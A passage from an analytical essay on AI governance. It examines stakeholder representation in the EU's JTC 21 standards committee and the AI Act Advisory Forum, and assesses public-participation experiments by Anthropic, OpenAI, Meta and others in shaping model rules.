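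SBS has the most powerful post of the four, because its working group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and checking that a system complies with the Act. But SBS is an odd representative of the public, because some small firms sell AI systems and will have to follow these standards themselves. Their interests still differ from those of multinationals. A firm with 12 employees benefits from a short standard it can apply without hiring a consultant, while a company that sells in 60 countries may care more about having the same rules everywhere.

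The categories also include no named place for many of the people the AI Act is supposed to protect, such as migrants, school pupils, hospital patients and people who face racial discrimination. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended adding categories to the regulation and increasing the funding to match. Some groups have joined without a reserved place, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies. The EU is revising the regulation, which may give it a chance to change the list. Intellera Consulting and Fraunhofer ISI surveyed companies in April as part of a study of the options (*Review of the EU Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

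### Two counts of the same committee

Nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members with their employers. Of the two available counts, one shows a business majority and the other does not.

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 names by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added others whom colleagues had described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. The committee's task group on inclusiveness instead sent the members a questionnaire in March 2025. The results are on an online platform closed to outsiders, but the Commission gave the Ombudsman a one-sentence summary.

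| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Method | LinkedIn and other public sources | Members' own answers |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies) | No separate figure |
| Academia and think tanks | 16% (23 people) | No separate figure |
| Civil society | 9% (13 people) | No separate figure |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together | No comparable figure | More than half |

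Both methods could mislead. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57 people. Consultants also have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee online, because advertising their work on standards can win them clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who does so. The Commission's summary of the questionnaire doesn't give the number of respondents, and members who care about inclusiveness were probably the most willing to fill it in.

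Much of the disagreement may be about who counts as "independents". Of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory classified, it placed 65 outside companies and consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, that group would have grown to 72, a majority. A self-employed consultant might honestly choose that label and still earn most of their income from one technology company.

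The European Commission used to agree with its critics on this point. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), it acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. It added that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that far more civil society experts were taking part than in other work on product safety. The membership may have changed before the questionnaire, but it seems just as likely that consultants were counted differently in the two statements.

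The make-up of the national mirror committees may matter more than either count, because these committees decide how the delegations vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. The British standards body, which still takes part after Brexit, had two civil society members out of 89.

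A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Microsoft could therefore help shape the position in each country, much as a Hong Kong conglomerate could use its subsidiaries to influence a functional constituency. It did not control three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on.

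Civil society groups can in principle use the same route. SaferAI, a non-profit, sent people to the November 2025 plenary as part of national delegations. However, HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024) reports that 8 of 14 member states had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups and academics take part in national standards work.

### Time, money and expertise

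Numbers alone are a poor measure of influence, and interviews help to explain why. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), reports on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, researchers attended committee meetings and interviewed 16 experts.

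Participants most often complain about time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting everyone's feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit organisation, waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A union that can attend only once a month will have much less influence than its membership suggests.

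Organisations with more money can more easily take part in standards committees, because experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. *Generative AI and international standardization* notes that a committee's chair and secretary are supposed to seek out affected groups that are missing, but that experts from universities and civil society still have to fit the work around other duties and find money for travel. Companies can also be represented through consultants, who do not have to declare publicly which clients they represent. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office.

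These studies rely on a few people who agreed to talk, and Corporate Europe Observatory was looking for evidence of corporate dominance. But a campaign group, a doctoral researcher and a policy institute all heard about the same lack of time and resources. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large companies typically have the advantage even when non-profit groups mobilise everything they can.

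The committee seems short of both technical and fundamental-rights expertise. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials at the November 2025 plenary blamed the delays largely on a lack of technical experts. Gornet found that the technical experts were confused by the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights, which earlier product standards had rarely involved. The committee has to turn a ban on discrimination, for example, into a test that an engineer can run on a recruitment system. The engineer may need an equality lawyer to explain which differences between groups are unlawful, but the lawyer may not know how to write the test. Giving the lawyer a seat therefore helps only if the two have enough time to work on it together.

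According to Gornet, standards organisations have avoided hard choices about values by keeping their standards general. This weakens the argument that unions and consumer groups need seats to settle those choices during drafting. If a standard only repeats the law's general principles, companies will make the choices later, in private, without unions or consumer groups.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

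By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the Public Enquiry.

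The boards also removed the Formal Vote for drafts that the national bodies approve at the Enquiry. In those cases, the committee saves the comments it received for the next version of the standard.

CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the four funded organisations and that the process remains open because everyone can still comment. But the measures reduce early influence on the text, which is the main advantage of a seat without a vote. Suppose ANEC notices at the Enquiry that a draft lets a company test its product only on young, healthy adults. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will contain the mistake. If the Commission then cites that edition, companies can rely on it until a corrected one replaces it.

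Choosing people who are "already active" also favours those who had the resources to take part before. The group might still be balanced, because ANEC and ETUC have been among the most active participants.

Delay also harms the public. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should not apply until standards or other support tools were available. Under that proposal, each month a consumer group spent improving a draft could have delayed the rules by another month. The Commission promised to check every requested standard before it went to Enquiry. These checks may catch serious legal errors, but Commission officials cannot know everything that a union or a disability organisation knows.

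### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was allowing private bodies to write law in secret. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice supported part of its case. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court said the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail and check the final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case brought by two groups seeking free access to standards, it confirmed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards the groups had requested.

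*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, responded with their own court challenge. Standards bodies fund their work partly by selling their documents, so free access threatens that income.

The 2024 ruling leaves access to documents from the drafting stage unresolved. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain confidential. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. This is a serious gap for a union or a patients' group, because by the time they have the right to read a standard, it is too late to influence it.

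The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would have to name their clients, minutes and working documents would be public, and societal interests would be better balanced.

Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected the rules on conflicts of interest for JTC 21 because the same requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it needs. The Commission also said that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that decide their own procedures.

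This is a good argument against excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, but a much weaker one against making people disclose their interests. A Microsoft engineer could declare an employer and a consultant a client, and both could keep drafting. The Commission's only comment on publishing the committees' composition and documents was that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That model includes selling finished standards, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of employers would reduce sales.

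Even the Commission has trouble finding out whom the experts work for. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes also need consent to reveal who else attended or whom those people represent.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It also found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the content of the standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the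 standards bodies to be more open.

The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's claim that it supervises the process properly. Critics can still argue that business has too much influence in JTC 21, because the Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct. A committee could be lopsided even if the officials who oversee it had done everything the law required.

### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act also gives outside groups seats on an Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, where member states meet, on how to apply the Act. The forum's membership must be balanced and include civil society, academia, start-ups and established industry. JTC 21 has no comparable rule about its overall composition, only a duty to involve certain interests and report on how it did so.

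According to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), 36 of the Forum's 174 members, or about 21 per cent, represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL campaigns for civil society and has a staff member on the Forum. It complains that only a fifth of the seats went to groups that promote rights and the public interest.

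Legal status only roughly shows whose interests an organisation represents. Many trade associations are non-profit bodies funded by companies, so 36 may be too high a count of public-interest groups. However, academics may defend the public interest without belonging to such a group. Deciding what balance means is harder. If civil society, academia, start-ups and industry each deserved a quarter of the seats, civil society should have had about 43. But start-ups and large companies share many interests, and together they would have half the seats. Hong Kong's "balanced participation" had the same weakness.

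The Commission finished choosing the Forum's members nine months after applications closed and did not set it up until June 2026. By then, much of the debate on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems and on the Commission's proposals to amend the AI Act had taken place without it. In April, more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers had urged the AI Office to speed up.

The Forum spent its first weeks more on organisation than on advice. In early July it still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs, and it had not settled how it would vote or who would sit on its working groups. These details could matter more than the 36 seats, because with 174 members, most of the substantive discussion will probably take place in smaller groups, and a non-profit organisation with one expert can join only a limited number of them.

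The Forum also only gives advice. Its members can tell the AI Office that a guideline would harm asylum seekers, but the AI Office can publish it anyway. They have less control over any text than an expert in a JTC 21 working group, who can suggest wording.

### Drafting the code of practice

Independent experts, rather than JTC 21 or a committee with reserved seats, drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

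Companies still had a special position. The AI Office invited model providers and national authorities to take part in drafting, while others had a supporting role. Providers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other groups did not attend. These workshops resembled a formal seat without a vote, because the process reserved them for a named group.

It made sense to talk to the companies separately, because the code needed their signatures and they know things about training and testing models that nobody else does. But civil society groups couldn't challenge what the companies said about cost or feasibility because they couldn't hear it. Publishing a summary of each workshop would have helped, while still giving the companies a chance to explain themselves.

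After the first draft in late 2024, with several rounds still to come, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the providers would do most of the work on the code's content. The independent experts remained the official drafters throughout. This is an important difference from JTC 21, where a company's employee may edit the standard that the company will follow. A company that wanted a weaker rule in the code had to persuade an academic drafter to write it, though it could also threaten not to sign.

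### Has a seat-holder changed a draft?

There is no public proof that pressure from any of the four funded organisations changed the content of an AI standard. The closest case is the standard on quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules.

ISO and the IEC already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert active in both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also edited the European work on the subject. Other experts objected that 42001 covered how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and JTC 21 finally agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart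 from it where necessary.

The result was a separate European draft, prEN 18286. In late 2025 it became the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC also proposed adopting 42001 as a European standard, but they expected 18286, not 42001, to support the AI Act.

This was a defeat for the companies that had wanted to rely on 42001, and it happened in the working group that SBS leads. But the Commission had also assessed 42001 and found it unsuitable, and its view alone could explain the outcome because it decides which standards to cite. Leading the group does not show that SBS argued for the change, since a convenor is supposed to help members reach agreement.

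The definition of risk also drew an objection. ISO and the IEC define risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, including its profits. The expert who worked on both committees feared that a company using this definition could weigh a threat to someone's rights against a business opportunity. Nobody had challenged the definition in the international AI committee until the experts saw what it would mean under European law. The Commission again agreed with the objection. A union or consumer expert may have raised it first, but the published accounts do not identify who did.

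Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the drafting groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and wanted to wait for the votes. People who spend years on a committee have a motive to believe it was worthwhile, so their assessment is weak evidence without examples.

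The seat-holders have changed how the committee works. SBS and ETUC together proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which began in January 2023. It publishes a newsletter on what the committee is drafting, ran the questionnaire and proposed ways to bring in more people. Without the group, outsiders would know much less about JTC 21. A seat without a vote might plausibly produce this kind of result, because the companies had to give up little.

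Researchers were able to measure bias in Medicare's fee committee because they had records of thousands of proposals and their outcomes. JTC 21 must have similar records, since its members were reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft in late 2025 alone. If CEN and CENELEC published such requests, along with each requester's name and employer and the committee's answer, researchers could compare how often the committee accepted requests from ETUC and from Microsoft.

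## Legitimacy and the alternative of broad public participation

Although the European Ombudsman cleared the Commission, people can still ask what right company engineers and consultants have to decide how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants. This question concerns normative legitimacy, a body's rightful claim to make rules. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has such a claim. A popular dictator may have only perceived legitimacy, and an honest election office may lose perceived legitimacy because of a false rumour.

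Reserved seats or consultation with the public as a whole might give a body either kind of legitimacy. AI companies have mostly tried public consultation. By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on public deliberation (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*).

### Where legitimacy comes from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of normative legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in a decision, and output legitimacy comes from the decision solving their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how the body reaches its decisions, including how open and accountable it is.

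For a rule on how a chatbot should respond when a teenager mentions suicide, input legitimacy depends on whether teenagers and parents could influence the rule. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether outsiders can see the drafts and the reasons for changes, and output legitimacy depends on whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

A company whose staff write every rule can still claim output legitimacy if its models help many people and hurt few. That claim is strongest where everyone agrees on what a good result is, as with preventing suicides. It is weak for the Model Spec's tobacco example, because people disagree about whether a polished business plan for selling cigarettes is a good result. Schmidt argues that a good process cannot make up for a lack of input or poor results, but that a secretive or corrupt process can discredit both. On this view, publishing a model specification helps,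 but it does not replace giving people a say in it.

### Which bodies people accept

Perceived legitimacy is easier to study, because researchers can describe a decision to people and ask whether they would accept it. Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters did this in Norway for their 2018 article *The Legitimacy of Representation* and found that people were more willing to accept a decision if the group that made it consisted of people like themselves or of experts. Both findings could support seats, since teenagers might trust a body with teenagers on it and patients might trust one with doctors. But a randomly chosen panel also contains people like oneself, without anyone having to list the groups first.

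In *All Male Panels?* (2019), Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo told Americans about a legislative committee considering rules on sexual harassment. Some people read that all its members were men, and others that half were women. People thought better of the balanced committee's decision even when it went against women's interests, and the effect was particularly strong among men. A company that put parents and teenagers on a committee and then outvoted them might therefore win more acceptance for a harmful rule than if it had left them out. The rule would seem more legitimate, but the company would have no better claim to make it.

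The outcome of a decision may also matter more than who makes it. After several experiments in Sweden, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that whether people accept a decision depends mainly on whether they like it. An earlier experiment of theirs in Swedish schools found that pupils saw a decision as more legitimate when they had voted on it themselves than when representatives or experts had made it. That is discouraging for any AI company with a billion users, because a panel of 1,000 would involve only one user in a million, and a committee with 20 seats would involve even fewer.

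Experiments that compare a panel of group delegates with a panel of citizens chosen by lot are rare, and none seems to concern AI rules. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments on interest groups that Anne Rasmussen and Stefanie Reher ran in Germany, Britain and the United States. People judged policymaking more favourably when different kinds of groups took part than when business groups dominated. This suggests that an unbalanced set of seats would do little to improve a body's reputation. It does not show whether the public would prefer a balanced set of seats to a random sample of citizens.

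### Surveys, lots and elections

A representative survey is the cheapest way to consult the public. It reaches many people quickly, but they answer alone and often without having thought about the subject.

Selection by lot means choosing participants at random, usually with adjustments so that they resemble the population. The participants then learn about a subject and discuss it. In a citizens' assembly, they meet over several weekends and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, they discuss proposals for a day or two and fill in the same questionnaire before and after.

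Unlike a survey or a lottery, an open election lets everyone take part and gives the winners a mandate. But it also favours candidates who are well known or well organised.

### ICANN's election

The best-known attempt to elect people to govern a global technology took place in 2000. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let anyone aged 16 or over with an email and a postal address register to elect five of its 19 directors, one from each region of the world. About 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 activated their membership with a code sent by post, and 34,035 voted, or roughly one in 10,000 internet users.

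Turnout was very uneven across regions. Voters in Asia and the Pacific cast 17,745 votes, partly because companies and organisations in several countries campaigned for national candidates, while voters in Africa cast 130. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club, and North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN. Auerbach later had to sue the organisation to inspect its records, and won.

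ICANN abandoned the elections in 2002. Its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a worldwide online vote was unworkable because ICANN could not reliably check who the voters were and a determined company or government could flood the register. A committee under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, had suggested limiting the vote to domain name holders, but the board did not adopt the plan. Critics suspected that the board ended the elections because it disliked the winners, and both explanations may be true. ICANN replaced the elections with an advisory committee for users, and in 2010 users' organisations gained the right to fill one seat on the board.

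An AI company would find it even harder to keep fake voters out, because software can now open accounts and write convincing messages by the thousand.

### What became of the French convention's advice

In October 2019 France brought together 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030. They met for seven weekends and adopted 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries, but he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends.

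Estimates differ on how much of the rest became law. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in 2021 that the government had taken up about 10 per cent of the proposals in full. Ministers claimed far more, because they included measures adopted in part. Many proposals survived in a weaker form. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again, they gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had followed their proposals.

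Ireland had more success with a citizens' assembly on abortion. In 2017 its 99 randomly chosen members recommended major changes to the law, and parliament put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year. About 66 per cent voted to remove it. The whole electorate made the final decision, so the assembly did not have to persuade politicians to follow its recommendations.

### Anthropic's public constitution

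In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how they turned the answers into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after trial runs without this filter produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful but excluded people who might still have to deal with a chatbot at a bank or benefits office.

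The work went through these steps.

1. The researchers wrote 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
2. Participants voted on statements using Polis, an online tool. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They wrote 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones that a constitution could not put into practice, which left 275.
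4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
5. The researchers took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
6. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained the model.

To measure breadth of support for a statement *s*, they multiplied the probability of agreement in each group:

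GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get in. Suppose group A contains 65 per cent of participants. A statement that 98 per cent of group A and 66 per cent of group B support has 87 per cent support overall, but its score is only 0.65, so it fails. One that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, even though slightly fewer people like it. (The real groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants reported.)

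*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the formula lets a large minority block a statement. But the formula protects only minorities that the software finds in the voting patterns, so deaf people who vote like everyone else on most subjects would not form a group. It also counts "pass" as a failure to agree, so a rule that matters a lot to a few people and not at all to the rest will usually lose.

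The public did consider at least one minority, people with disabilities. Its constitution said the model should be accessible and adaptable to them, which Anthropic's constitution had not specifically said. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules, but weaker evidence that the model followed them, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that.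 The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two rules conflicted, and settling such conflicts is much of the difficulty in writing a model specification.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company reported that it had added a principle on disability from the public process to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that list of principles with the text its staff wrote. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The questions included how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The company can therefore reach far more than 1,000 people.

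### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI first funded outside experiments through its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. By February 2025 OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had informed some changes to the Model Spec.

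A larger effort followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant looked at between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

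People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with only one model's interpretation of a vague document, and OpenAI accepts that a different model might interpret it differently.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and staff decided what to do with them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the main outcomes.

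| Proposal | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission, whatever the party or topic | Adopted |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred for more research and safeguards |

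OpenAI adopted the change that clarified one of its existing rules, but did not adopt the two proposals that would have allowed something new. It had a reasonable argument for refusing the second, that a person who ranks single answers has no reason to think about a campaign sending a million tailored messages. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety. But these arguments for overruling participants are also arguments for giving them more information and time. OpenAI admits that it did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

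OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. People outside the company therefore have the least influence on the rules that users and businesses cannot override.

Seven weeks after the deferral, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to heavy criticism of the announcement by saying that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). A survey showing public support had not persuaded the critics that the decision was legitimate.

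### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has relied on deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums and runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read background material, talk in software-moderated online groups of eight to ten, and question experts. The numbers below come from Meta and, for 2022, from the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

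| Forum | Countries | Participants | Change that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, bullying in virtual reality | 32 | More than 6,300 | A tool that detects abusive speech and mutes it |
| 2023, principles for chatbots | 4 | 1,545 | User notices, approach to memory, more neutral default |
| 2024, personalised AI agents | 5 | 887 | None named |
| 2025, uses of AI agents, with five other companies | 2 | 503 | None named |

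The forums have shrunk while Meta's AI products have spread to about a billion people a month.

The 2023 forum is the most relevant to model specifications. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 completed the weekend forum. Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

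The forum must have attracted people with an unusual interest in AI, although Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. Nearly 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while the Pew Research Center had found that summer that only about 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differed slightly, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The control group of 1,108 people does not solve this problem, because the organisers drew it from the same volunteers. It can show whether deliberation changed people's minds, but not whether their views were typical to begin with.

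Participants in all four countries viewed AI more favourably afterwards. In Spain, for example, the share who saw its impact as positive rose from 66 to 75 per cent. Participants may have learned something reassuring, or the format may have influenced them.

According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on past conversations as long as users knew about it. The company says the result shaped its approach to chatbot memory. Meta also had a commercial reason to build a chatbot that remembers its users, so the forum may have mostly confirmed an existing plan.

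Participants also stressed the needs of vulnerable users. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The forum had included only adults and gave nobody a right to see those rules. A child-protection organisation with even a non-voting seat among the drafters would have had a good chance of spotting the passage before a journalist did.

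### The newest exercises

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the 2025 forum, the first to involve several companies. Participants from India and the United States were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, unless people could approve the final step (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces a larger forum, with more companies, for 2026.

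Public authorities could use the same method. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to deliberate on Colorado's law about automated decisions, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to its 2025 data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many of them written by the participants. Some contradict each other. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion told the model to leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another told it to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, but neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant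 views among participants. Participants also did not see or rate the criteria that others had added, so someone with unusual knowledge of Senegal had no chance to convince the rest.

The Collective Intelligence Project plans to turn its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI, into a permanent service in 2026. Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*. In *What Comes First, Global Democracy or its Technologies?*, Malkin and Goni place this year's Global Citizens' Assembly in a line with earlier experiments in worldwide deliberation.

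*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical idea, in which AI agents deliberate with one another on behalf of human users, so that people who cannot spare a weekend are still represented. The obvious risk is that an agent argues for what its developer trained it to treat as reasonable, and the developer would have an interest in the outcome when the subject is AI rules.

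### Landemore's global consultation

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a far bigger exercise with three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into an interim global constitution that shows where regions disagree. In the second, people would discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI facilitating. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier texts.

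Landemore would prefer to begin with face-to-face assemblies but thinks there may not be time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, and no government can hold a two-way conversation on that scale.

Landemore acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. People who use chatbots do not represent humanity, and models can distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries and tended to compress moral differences. Using several models together would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all. Landemore therefore wants human deliberation to check the first draft.

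Landemore responds to the problem of unrepresentative users by pointing out that early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. But American women waited more than 130 years after the US constitution for a national right to vote. The interim text could similarly become the standard before anyone consulted people who avoid chatbots or cannot afford a phone. The slower tiers would prevent this only if somebody paid for them after the companies had a document they could call democratic.

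The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore hopes it would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners can hold against them. Countries and companies that refused to take part might lose access to shared safety research or to chips. Expecting this to sway the leading developers seems optimistic, since they already have both.

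### Who chooses the questions

Sponsors of public participation exercises nearly always decide what the public may discuss. OpenAI chose the requests people saw, and Meta chose the countries. Neither asked participants whether someone outside the company should approve its rules. Anthropic let people write their own statements, but its team removed some as irrelevant, including one that an AI should report illegal activity.

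The same complaint applies to governments. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two citizens' panels, one on virtual worlds for the European Commission and one on AI for Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. They argue that the organisers framed the subject so that citizens ended up supporting existing policy, which large technology companies had helped to shape. Both panels included demonstrations that resembled a trade fair, which is a poor setting for learning why one might not want a technology. Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with a policy for good reasons, and an observer's interpretation cannot prove that a different format would have produced different advice.

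Organisers can reduce the problem by letting outsiders check the material, as the 2025 industry forum did with academics and civil society groups. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has gone further by letting a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, decide which subjects its citizens' assemblies will discuss. No AI company has given randomly chosen people the power to decide what is discussed.

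A group with a seat can more easily raise something the sponsor has left out, but even the unions and consumer groups on the European AI committee work through a list of topics that the Commission wrote.

### After the participants go home

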